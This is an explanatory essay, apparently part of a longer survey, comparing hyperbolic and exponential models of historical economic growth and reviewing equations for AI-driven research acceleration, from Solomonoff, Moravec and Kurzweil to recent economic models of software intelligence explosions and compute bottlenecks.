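Christiano's main argument for the hyperbola is its simplicity. Hanson's models have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three, so Hanson's models should fit better even if they are wrong. Christiano had also fitted curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously but with large random shocks, and found that two unrelated exponentials, joined at a convenient date, often matched them well. He suspects that people take the phases seriously only because historians already speak of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and that this tradition is based on the same kind of guesswork as the old population figures.

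Garfinkel gives the historians' explanations more credit. Foragers who move around can't accumulate much capital. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, most of their people had no schooling, and organised research hardly existed. Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes a jump less likely unless they all changed together, because causes that change at different times produce gradual acceleration. Garfinkel thinks they did change together and influenced one another. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages combined with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

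Roodman objects that Garfinkel tested too narrow a claim. A singularity requires only that b be greater than zero, so evidence against b = 1 does not refute most of the hyperbolic view. He also objects to judging curves by eye. Any curve fits any data if the analyst may call every discrepancy an error, so a fair comparison must state in advance how large the errors should be and how they depend on one another. Hanson's paper has no such error model. Still, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, partly because his own model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution. He has not yet seen a simple differential equation that produces such episodes.

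### The two forms on the same data

Hanson fitted a hyperbola to his series as well. In the table, the growth from 2000 to 2019 follows from his fitted values:

| Curve | Average error | Output in 2019 divided by output in 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperbola | 10% | infinite from 2004 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 1.8% | about 2.4 |
| Three exponentials joined by CES | 1.7% | about 2.7 |

World output doubled. The comparison isn't exact, because De Long multiplied modern output by four to allow for better products since 1800, according to *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list post about a draft of Hanson's paper. A similar allowance would raise the actual growth factor to about 2.3. The plain sum did well, the CES version predicted a speed-up that hasn't come, and this hyperbola failed within four years. Roodman's hyperbola, which used a different method and data up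 to 2019, gave a median date of 2047, so it has not failed yet.

A hyperbola and a series of exponentials can both follow the long rise because the hyperbola roughly smooths out the steps in Hanson's growth rates. In his fit, the growth rate rose 246-fold while output rose about 480-fold, and then 144-fold while output rose about 190-fold. A power law with p of about 1.9 gives the same overall rise in the growth rate. The 54 data points contain far less independent information than their number suggests. For Hanson's view, they amount to two transitions. Christiano divides the record into the time before 10,000 BCE, the time from then to 1500, and the time since, and says that each counts about equally on the hyperbolic view, which leaves that view with three observations, two of them very poor.

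Neither side claims much certainty. Garfinkel regards the two accounts as about equally plausible, and Christiano says "maybe, maybe not" on whether history implies that growth will soon accelerate. Davidson describes a similar position, whose holders trust no specific model but assign some probability to explosive growth because growth has sped up before.

Better population estimates for 3000 BCE to 1500 CE could help distinguish a series of exponentials from a hyperbola. In Hanson's fit, growth stays close to 0.08 per cent a year for almost all of this period, whereas on a hyperbola with p = 2, a population ten times larger has ten times the growth rate. Regions that had no contact with one another could provide more transitions to study, if researchers date the arrival of farming independently of the growth it is supposed to explain. Hanson's model also implies that growth picked up smoothly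 between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the sudden revolution in human behaviour that some archaeologists place around 50,000 years ago.

A new acceleration would be the clearest test. If the growth rate jumped and then held steady for several doublings, that would favour exponential phases, while a rate that kept rising with each doubling would favour hyperbolic growth. Observing five doublings would take ten weeks if the economy doubled every two weeks, and ten years if it doubled every two years.

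## Early equations for machines that improve themselves

The historical curves describe economies in which people made the discoveries. Between 1985 and 2003, three computer scientists wrote equations in which machines make some or all of the discoveries. They started from assumptions about how computers might speed up the design of better computers, and only one fitted a curve to data. In all three models, the capability stock is computing power, measured per dollar or per machine.

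### Solomonoff's community of machine researchers

Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, gives the simplest version of the argument in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people design them, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the design work. After the first doubling, the systems think twice as fast and finish the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … adds up to 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, speed would double monthly from the sixth doubling on and stay finite. The calculation assumes that machines do all the research from the start and that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

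Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let machines join the human researchers gradually. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The two equations are

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The second equation makes the growth rate of x proportional to the size of the community, and the constant a, 0.173, makes x double every four years if people work alone. Combining the equations gives

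dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the growth exponent is 2. The square appears because more researchers make computing cheaper, which lets the same budget buy more researchers. The size of the community therefore becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff put the wait at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. Growth seems slow for most of that time. With R = 0.1, the community hasn't quite doubled after five years. It is about twelve times its original size after ten years and becomes infinite about a year later.

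Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. Falling prices would bring that down to 100 million by 2025, and spending ten million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1. If the software existed by 2025, the equations would reach infinity in about 2036. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

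The result depends on the second equation, and Solomonoff had evidence for only part of it. Computing costs had been halving about every four years, through vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had yet discovered, he admitted he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He offered no evidence that doubling the number of researchers would make costs halve twice as fast. In Jones's notation, he set λ to 1 and β to 0, which means that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. The chip study by Bloom, Jones and their co-authors is strong evidence against this pair of assumptions. If Solomonoff's equation had applied to the 18-fold increase in researchers in that study, chip density would have ended up doubling about every six weeks instead of every two years.

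He also had no working example of a machine that could do research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat could not get his program Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

### Moravec's search for the borderline

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec varied the assumptions to see when the infinity disappears. He let W be the world's knowledge and V the power of a computer, and assumed that V = e^W, so each added unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1 and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V and V reaches infinity at a finite date.

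In the case he thought most realistic, both contribute, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Because V = e^W, this is the same as

dV/dt = V + V²

The first term represents the work of people and the second that of machines. The V² term causes the singularity, but it is negligible while V is small. When machines contribute 1 per cent as much as people, computing power grows only 1 per cent faster than it would under people alone, so someone measuring computer speeds would see an ordinary exponential. If people alone would double computing power every two years, as in Moore's law, the singularity is then about 13 years away, which is less than seven of those doubling times. When machines contribute as much as people, it is two years away, or exactly one doubling time.

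Moravec supported V = e^W with examples, not data. In his examples, a better sorting method, a simpler processor design and a denser type of circuit each multiply the benefit of the others. But he called the assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge may take more computation. In the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson quoted a further objection to this kind of model from the programmer Hal Finney, who doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and ever more computers and people would become harder to coordinate.

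Moravec therefore weakened the link between knowledge (W) and computing power (V). The model still produced a singularity when he replaced e^W with e raised to the square root of W, or even to its fourth root. Setting V = W gave exponential growth with no singularity, but V = W² produced one again. V = W² holds if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

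In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked more closely at the gap between these two cases. In the table, x starts at 1 with the same initial speed for every equation. The values follow from his solutions.

| dx/dt | x at t = 1 | x at t = 5 | Singularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 2.72 | 148 | never |
| x^1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | t = 10 |
| x(1 + ln x) | 5.57 | about 10^64 | never |
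| x(1 + (ln x)²) | 4.75 | infinite | t = 1.57 |
| x(1 + ln x)² | infinite | infinite | t = 1 |

If dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), x follows a double exponential, in which the proportional growth rate itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite at all times. Squaring the logarithm, so that dx/dt = x(1 + (ln x)²), brings back the singularity. This second curve is still behind the double exponential at t = 1 but reaches infinity soon afterwards.

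Whether a curve has a singularity is also a poor guide to how fast it grows. The double exponential never becomes infinite, yet at t = 5 it has reached about 10^64, while the p = 1.1 curve, which does become infinite, has reached only 1,024. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a narrow range of equations that, like the double exponential's, produce faster than exponential growth without a singularity. It suggests that AI research could fall into this range if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they benefit slightly from one another's work.

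### Kurzweil's equations and his 49 machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose a double exponential because he thought the record of computing followed one. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) began with a weaker link between knowledge and computing power than Moravec's. He assumed that computing power per unit of cost is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give exponential growth, dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

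When he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, the growth rate was rising. Speed had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year in the 1990s. He therefore added spending on computation, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially for reasons outside the model:

dW/dt = c₂NV

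The growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so it rises exponentially too. The formula that Kurzweil printed in 2001 is in fact milder, because it simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. Sandberg repeats this form in his survey and also calls it a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, has the right solution:

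W = W₀ exp[(g/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]

Here g is the starting growth rate of knowledge and b is the growth rate of spending.

The result depends on the spending term, but that term doesn't match the curve Kurzweil fitted to his machines, in which the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. If the equation is right, spending on computation must also have risen only 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. The appendix puts spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At 1.2 per cent growth, it would have been nearly 300 billion dollars a year in 1900, before there were any electronic computers. Actual spending must have grown far faster, so it had a much weaker effect on the pace of progress than the equation requires.

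The data also fit other kinds of growth. With the three doubling times placed at the midpoints of their periods (1930, 1958 and 1995), an exponential decline matches them to within about 5 per cent. A straight line that reaches zero in about 2026 matches them equally well. Doubling times that fall in a straight line to zero indicate hyperbolic growth, so these three numbers are consistent with either a double exponential or a singularity.

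They also don't show what caused the acceleration. In Kurzweil's equation, computing power drives the growth of knowledge, but his data series begins with the mechanical calculators of the 1890s, whose successors were designed by people. He argues that better computers are tools for designing better computers. This was certainly true by 2001, but he did not measure how much they contributed. Eliezer Yudkowsky later criticised this kind of curve fitting, arguing that all the data came from human brains, whose speed had not changed.

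In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil considered exponents above 1 but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear finite. Sandberg's answer, that a model doesn't have to hold for all time, applies here too. Kurzweil also derives his double exponential from the value of networks. He estimates that a network's value to each of its n users rises with the logarithm of n, so its total value rises with n log n. Adding a term like this to the growth of knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, the third equation in the table. The logarithm is a guess about how much people gain from a larger network. If it were replaced by any positive power of n, however small, W would reach infinity in a finite time.

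### How small differences in returns decide the outcome

Sandberg asks why spending on computation should grow independently of knowledge in Kurzweil's model, since better technology makes the economy richer. If spending (N) rose in proportion to knowledge (W), the same equations would produce a singularity. Even a weak link would be enough. If N grows as the 0.1 power of W, so that doubling knowledge raises spending by 7 per cent, then dW/dt is proportional to W^1.1 and knowledge still becomes infinite in finite time. If N rises only with the logarithm of W, knowledge grows double exponentially but always stays finite. Kurzweil had no data on how spending responds to knowledge, so he could not tell which case applies.

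Several weak feedbacks can also produce a singularity together. Sandberg describes a growth model in which both knowledge and capital, such as machines and laboratories, speed up research, and a fixed share of output goes into new capital. Suppose the elasticity of new knowledge is 0.6 with respect to existing knowledge and 0.5 with respect to capital. The sum is 1.1, and because this is above 1, the model reaches infinity even with a fixed population. If the first elasticity were 0.4, the sum would be 0.9 and there would be no singularity. Sandberg concludes that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

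When the outcome is this sensitive, modellers can easily get the result they expect. Sandberg notes that economists usually choose equations for knowledge that rule out explosive growth, because they consider it unrealistic. He also warns that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. Data could correct either bias only if they covered the feedback in question, and he thinks records of past growth probably can't support or refute models of an intelligence explosion.

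All three authors had to assume the share of research that machines would do, because the actual share was close to zero when they wrote. Solomonoff counted a machine with the computing power of a brain as one scientist. Moravec added computing power, V, to the human contribution, and Kurzweil made all new knowledge proportional to computing power.

### Whether faster machines are more intelligent

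Hutter's objection applies even if the machines do all the research. He distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a computer simulating a society of minds runs twice as fast, the minds and their surroundings speed up together, so the minds have the same thoughts in the same order and notice no change. An outside observer sees twice as much happen per year, but no individual mind has become more intelligent. At infinite speed, the observer would immediately get every idea the society was ever going to have, but these might not include ideas that only a more intelligent society could reach.

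None of the three models has a separate term for the quality of thought. Solomonoff came closest to one in an afterthought to his article. He argued that the parts of one large machine would share information far better than separate people can, so multiplying its capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n. He gave no measurements, and his argument is about better cooperation rather than better ideas.

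The best reply to Hutter is that the fast minds can do research on intelligence itself. If a society of human-level researchers would need a century to find a better design for minds, the same society running a hundred times faster would find it in a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "labour explosion" for the result of models in which only the efficiency of AI grows. It similarly treats this result as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could at any time also work on becoming more intelligent.

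This reply works only if more thinking keeps leading to better minds, and the rate of progress depends on how much thinking each improvement takes. If each improvement in intelligence takes ten times as much work as the one before, a society that runs a million times faster gets only about six more improvements in the same number of years. If each improvement takes the same amount of work, it gets a million times as many. The reply also assumes that thinking is enough, but faster thinking doesn't shorten a physical experiment that takes a year.

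## Economists' models of AI doing AI research

Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil had to assume how much research a better computer would do. Economists have tried to model the same feedback loop with a theory that already describes human research. They take Jones's equation, which accounts for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, and replace the researchers with AI systems.

### AI labour in Jones's equation

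In Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), L is the number of researchers. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work that one unit of computing power can do. If AI systems can do research as well as people, the total amount of AI labour is computing power C times efficiency:

L = CA

For example, a data centre that can run 10,000 AI researchers can run 20,000 after a software improvement that halves the computing power each one needs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this expression into Jones's equation:

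dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the power law with

p = 1 + λ − β

With a human staff of fixed size, the exponent was 1 − β. Automation adds λ to the exponent because every gain in efficiency also adds workers. Solomonoff's assumptions, λ = 1 and β = 0, give an exponent of 2, as in his own model.

The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the return to research, r = λ/β, is greater than 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles AI labour, which supports r further doublings of efficiency at an unchanged growth rate. If r is above 1, each doubling supports more than one further doubling, so growth speeds up.

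In the two cases below, λ is 0.6 and only β differs.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return to research r | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Growth exponent p | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in growth rate from doubled AI labour | +52% | +52% |
| Change in growth rate from harder ideas | −24% | −43% |
| Net change for each doubling of A | +15% | −13% |

Software improves itself in both cases, but progress accelerates only when β is 0.4.

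The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is again 1.5, but p is 1.1 instead of 1.2, so the singularity takes twice as long to arrive from the same starting growth rate. Forecasting a date therefore requires separate estimates of λ and β.

Cunningham and colleagues' general rule for combining feedback loops is to multiply the elasticities along each loop and then add the products. Here one loop runs directly from A to new ideas and has strength 1 − β. The other runs from A through AI labour to new ideas and has strength 1 × λ. Growth accelerates by itself if the sum is above 1. Full automation creates the second loop but doesn't guarantee that it is strong enough to bring the sum above 1.

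### Conditions for an explosion in growth theory

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature on self-improving AI to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who treat both research and the production of goods as collections of tasks. People do some of the tasks, and capital, which includes computers, does the rest. The paper distinguishes two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

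Automating the production of goods gives a Type I explosion. Once machines make everything, including more machines, output equals the level of technology, A, times the stock of capital, K. If a fixed share s of output goes into new machines, and nothing wears out, output grows at the rate g + sA, where g is the growth rate of technology. If g is 2 per cent a year and sA starts at 3 per cent, the economy initially grows by 5 per cent a year. Because sA doubles every 35 years, growth reaches 8 per cent after 35 years and 14 per cent after 70. People still produce the ideas, at their usual pace.

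Automating research is more drastic. With capital K doing all the research, the equation for ideas becomes

dA/dt = K A^(1−β)

Better technology raises output, and part of that output pays for more capital, which does more research. Aghion and colleagues prove that this produces a Type II explosion if β is below 1. Their equation has no duplicated work, so λ is 1 and the condition is the same as r > 1. In their model, AI labour grows because a richer economy builds more machines, whereas in the derivation above it grows because the same machines run better software.

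Much of the evidence from human research suggests that β is high, and Aghion and colleagues ask whether the same would be true of AI. People need years to learn what others have already discovered, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. An AI system that can absorb far more of that knowledge may not have this problem. But if ideas get harder to find because researchers have used up the best ones, AI would not change which ideas are left to find. Estimates of β from human research mix these two causes, so they may be too high for AI, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how much each cause contributes.

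Partial automation is harder to analyse because the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily automated tasks can make up for the ones that people still do. If the elasticity is above 1, growth in the model explodes even without further automation, because researchers aren't essential and accumulating capital is enough. Aghion and colleagues find this implausible and concentrate on values below 1, where every task is essential. In that case, automating one more batch of research tasks raises growth only temporarily. But if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2 per cent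 a year.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, an explosion is possible before machines do everything. Let m be the share of research tasks that machines do, q their share of the tasks in producing goods, and σ the elasticity of output with respect to technology. The condition for a singularity is

σ/(1−q) × m/β > 1

Each fraction describes half of the loop. A doubling of technology eventually supports σ/(1−q) doublings of capital, and a doubling of capital supports m/β doublings of technology. Growth explodes if the product of the two fractions is greater than one, because each doubling of technology then leads to more than one further doubling. When q, m and β are all one half, this happens if σ is greater than one half. With σ = 1 and Roodman's β of about 4 for the American economy, the shares q and m, if equal, would have to exceed 80 per cent.

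Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong and points to a correct proof by the economist Philip Trammell, so the condition still holds.

### An explosion in software alone

In these models, growth in AI labour can come from new machines, but chip factories take years to build. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen with no new hardware. The article was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They use "software" to mean everything other than chips that makes AI systems better, including architecture, training methods, data, and the tools that let a model work on longer problems.

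According to the article, soon after AI systems can do all the work of AI research, existing computers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would produce a one-time jump in the speed of progress. Progress would then keep accelerating only if AI researchers improved fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which is again the condition r > 1. On the article's account, r probably exceeds 1 for AI software, although the estimates are very uncertain.

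A worked example shows how much each part contributes. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. Suppose automation multiplies research effort by ten, which is modest compared with what the article expects. With λ = 0.6, progress becomes about four times as fast, and the first doubling takes roughly six weeks. The time needed to make software 1,000 times as efficient is then:

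| | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
| --- | --- |
| Old pace, one doubling every six months | 5 years |
| Jump, then r = 0.75 | 2.7 years |
| Jump, then r = 1.5 | 8 months |

With r = 1.5, the singularity comes about three months after the 1,000-fold gain. With r = 0.75, progress slows from the start, but the pace falls back to one doubling every six months only after the full 1,000-fold gain. So a feedback loop too weak for an explosion can still allow several years of unusually fast progress if the initial jump is large. The example assumes that efficiency has room to improve 1,000-fold and that research needs only AI labour.

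Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles to their scenario that the formula for p leaves out. Fixed computing power limits the number of experiments, and training a new model can take months. They reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so both could get faster as software improves.

### Research sectors that feed one another

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops: AI can write better software, design better chips, and, with robots, build more chips. It gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of being strong enough to accelerate by itself, rising to 75 per cent for software and chip design together and 90 per cent for all three loops. These are rough judgments that leave aside regulation and conflict. The estimates rise because the loops reinforce one another,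 since better chips speed up software research and better software speeds up chip research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) generalise this idea in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has many research sectors, each with its own version of Jones's equation. Progress or automation in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive. They derive a condition for explosive growth that covers the whole network of sectors.

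An example with two sectors, software and chip design, shows how such a condition works. Suppose that spending on chips is fixed, so that AI labour is proportional to chip performance times software efficiency. Suppose also that AI does all the software research, with r = 0.75, but only 5 per cent of the chip design research, meaning that a doubling of AI labour adds 0.05 of a doubling to research effort. Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research effort has historically produced about 5 doublings of performance per dollar. At that rate, the extra 0.05 of a doubling produces 0.25 of a doubling in chip performance.

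| | Each doubling of software efficiency supports | Each doubling of chip performance supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further doublings of software efficiency | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Further doublings of chip performance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose software efficiency has just doubled three times and chip performance once. Those four doublings support 4 × 0.75 = 3 further doublings of software and 4 × 0.25 = 1 further doubling of chips. The next round is the same as the last, so growth can continue at a steady exponential rate.

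If AI does 10 per cent of chip research, the numbers in the bottom row become 0.5. After three doublings of software and two of chips, the next round can have 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 doublings of software and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 of chips, 1.25 times as many of each. Every round supports a larger one, so the model reaches a singularity.

The factor from one round to the next, when the two sectors keep the same proportions, is the dominant eigenvalue of the table. If AI does no chip research, it is 0.75 and growth slows down. It rises to 1 when 5 per cent of chip research is automated and to 1.25 at 10 per cent. The same calculation works for any number of sectors, with one row and one column for each. Growth becomes explosive when the dominant eigenvalue is above 1, even if growth in each sector would die out by itself.

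An estimate of r below 1 for software rules out an explosion in software alone, but is little evidence against one in a network that includes chips. In the example, a small amount of automation has a large effect because the return to chip research is so high, at 5. Forethought cautions that this figure covers all inputs to hardware research, including physical ones, and that the return to AI labour alone would be lower. With a return of 2, AI would have to do more than 12.5 per cent of chip research to raise the eigenvalue above 1.

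### Output that pays for more research

Davidson and Alexander argued that AI would restore the historical link by which higher output led to more researchers. Davidson and colleagues add this link to their network as an economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances more research. This loop can operate even if AI makes no new discoveries about AI.

A single equation shows how the economic loop can tip the balance. Suppose that computing power is no longer fixed but rises with output, and that a one per cent gain in software efficiency raises output by η (eta) per cent. AI labour is then proportional to A^(1+η), and the growth exponent becomes

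p = 1 + λ(1+η) − β

The exponent was 0.8 in the earlier case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8. With the economic loop, it exceeds 1 if η is greater than one third. When η = 0.5 it is 1.1, so a process that would have slowed down now reaches a singularity.

Today η must be far below one third for the economy as a whole. When an industry accounts for 2 per cent of costs, a one per cent gain in its efficiency raises total output by only about 0.02 per cent. The economic loop should therefore become strong only after AI does a large share of all work. A different loop may start sooner within the AI industry, because companies' revenue can rise much faster than total output and they can spend it on more computers. That loop lasts only as long as customers and investors keep supplying more money.

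The assumption that spending rises with output also needs a reason, because it can fail. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which machines do the first step of each innovation and people have to do the second. If machines become so fast that each innovation is replaced almost immediately, nobody can profit from it, and companies stop paying for the human step. Innovation then tapers off despite the better machines. Governments or companies might find ways around this, but using a fixed investment rate means assuming that they do.

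### What the six-year result depends on

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

The simulation takes the automation of software research as given, so it is not a forecast that a singularity will occur by 2032. In a model of this kind, the length of the wait depends on several inputs:

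- the speed of progress when the feedback begins, including any jump from automation itself
- λ and β in each research sector
- how much progress in one sector helps research in the others
- the share of research that AI does outside software, here 5 per cent
- how much extra output AI produces, and how much of it pays for research and computing power
- how easily automated tasks can replace the tasks that people still do, and how quickly the remaining ones are automated

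Small errors in these inputs can greatly change the predicted date of a singularity. A single power law that starts with a six-month doubling time reaches infinity in six years if p is 1.12, which requires β = 0.48 when λ = 0.6. If β were 0.54, it would take twelve years, and if β were 0.6, there would be no singularity. All three values of β are well within the uncertainty about how quickly ideas for better AI get harder to find. A network has more such inputs, and some of their errors will cancel out, but others will add up.

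In these models, the condition for explosive growth is more useful than the predicted date. It shows which combinations of feedback and diminishing returns lead to acceleration, and researchers can try to measure each factor separately. It also shows that a single number, such as r for software, can't settle the argument.

### More efficient is not the same as more intelligent

Hutter's distinction between faster minds and more intelligent ones matters here too, because these models mostly describe growth in the amount of AI labour. In the formula L = CA, a better system counts as more copies of the old one.

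Eth and Davidson acknowledge this limitation. They distinguish efficiency improvements, which let a system do the same work with less computing power, from capability improvements, which let it do new things or do old ones better. They think capability improvements may have contributed more to recent progress, but these are much harder to measure. For example, developers made ChatGPT by training an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold useful conversations and giving it a simple interface. This made it far more useful, but there is no obvious way to quantify how much the software improved.

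Developers can partly convert gains in efficiency into gains in capability. If training becomes more efficient, they can use the same computing power to train a larger, more capable model instead of running more copies of the old one. An economic model that includes only labour leaves out this choice, so it can't show how much that choice would speed up research.

Aghion and colleagues model the intelligence of a self-improving machine with the same power law, replacing A with intelligence and assuming an exponent above 1. They don't derive this exponent from anything known about research, and it would be hard to estimate without a unit of intelligence. They also separate cognitive tasks from physical ones. In their model, even infinite intelligence would lead to infinite output only if physical tasks were inessential or if intelligence could keep improving the technology for them.

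Cunningham and colleagues partly fill the gap by putting AI capability between software efficiency and research. The core loop then has two links, from efficiency to capability and from capability to new algorithms, and its strength is the product of their elasticities. This allows for AI that gets better as well as cheaper, and for AI that improves mainly at AI research, with much smaller gains in the broader skills that the rest of the economy needs.

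## The view that scarce inputs hold growth back

In the simplest model of automated AI research, AI labour is the only input that grows, and every gain in efficiency feeds back into research. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments, data, human judgement, chips and power stations. Some economists and AI researchers argue that these inputs will stay scarce when AI labour becomes plentiful, which will weaken the feedback loop. How much it weakens depends mostly on how well extra labour can substitute for the scarce inputs.

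### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is not the σ in Aghion and colleagues' condition for a singularity. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per researcher.

The constant-elasticity (CES) formula that Hanson used to join his growth modes can also combine the inputs to research. It assumes that σ is the same however much of each input there is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for research effort R:

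R = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is computing power for experiments, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = K^γ L^(1−γ).

In a simple example, the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, and AI labour then grows 1,000-fold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), so research effort rises from 1 to 1/0.5005, or just under 2. If σ is 1, then R = √(KL), and research effort rises about 32-fold.

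| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, fixed computing power limits research effort. The limit is very low at σ = 0.5, but at 0.9 effort can still rise 512-fold. A value slightly below 1 would therefore prevent labour alone from accelerating research forever, but labour could still cause a very large temporary acceleration.

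Whitfill and Wu put this formula into Jones's equation, with AI labour proportional to software efficiency A and computing power fixed. In Jones's notation, growth is explosive under these conditions:

- σ above 1: λ > β
- σ equal to 1: (1−γ)λ > β
- σ below 1: β < 0

When σ is above 1, an explosion requires r > 1. When σ = 1 and the inputs have equal weights, r must exceed 2. When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as A grows. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without any AI.

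The loop can still speed up for a while when σ is below 1, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Take λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, and suppose labour is so scarce at first that 1 per cent more of it raises research effort by 0.91 per cent. The growth exponent is then about 1.15. By the time labour has grown fivefold, another 1 per cent raises effort by only 0.67 per cent, so the exponent has dropped to 1 and progress slows from there.

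### What AI may be unable to multiply

Cunningham and colleagues list five possible bottlenecks: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. They cite one estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while the final training runs of released models took 10 per cent. Data may be less of a problem. They also cite an argument that most progress in algorithms has the same effect as having more data. If so, a shortage of data need not stop that progress. Physical work matters because computing power can't grow without factories, power stations and people to build them.

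The argument about human judgement comes partly from people who train AI models. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI agents will be good at lowering a single measured error. But developers of a leading model have to improve many things at once, and he thinks this takes intuition that current systems lack. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same limit. He also expects people to keep deciding how companies use billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

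Lambert concludes that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. His evidence is mostly experience with systems that still need supervision. This is stronger evidence that judgement limits AI research now than that it always will.

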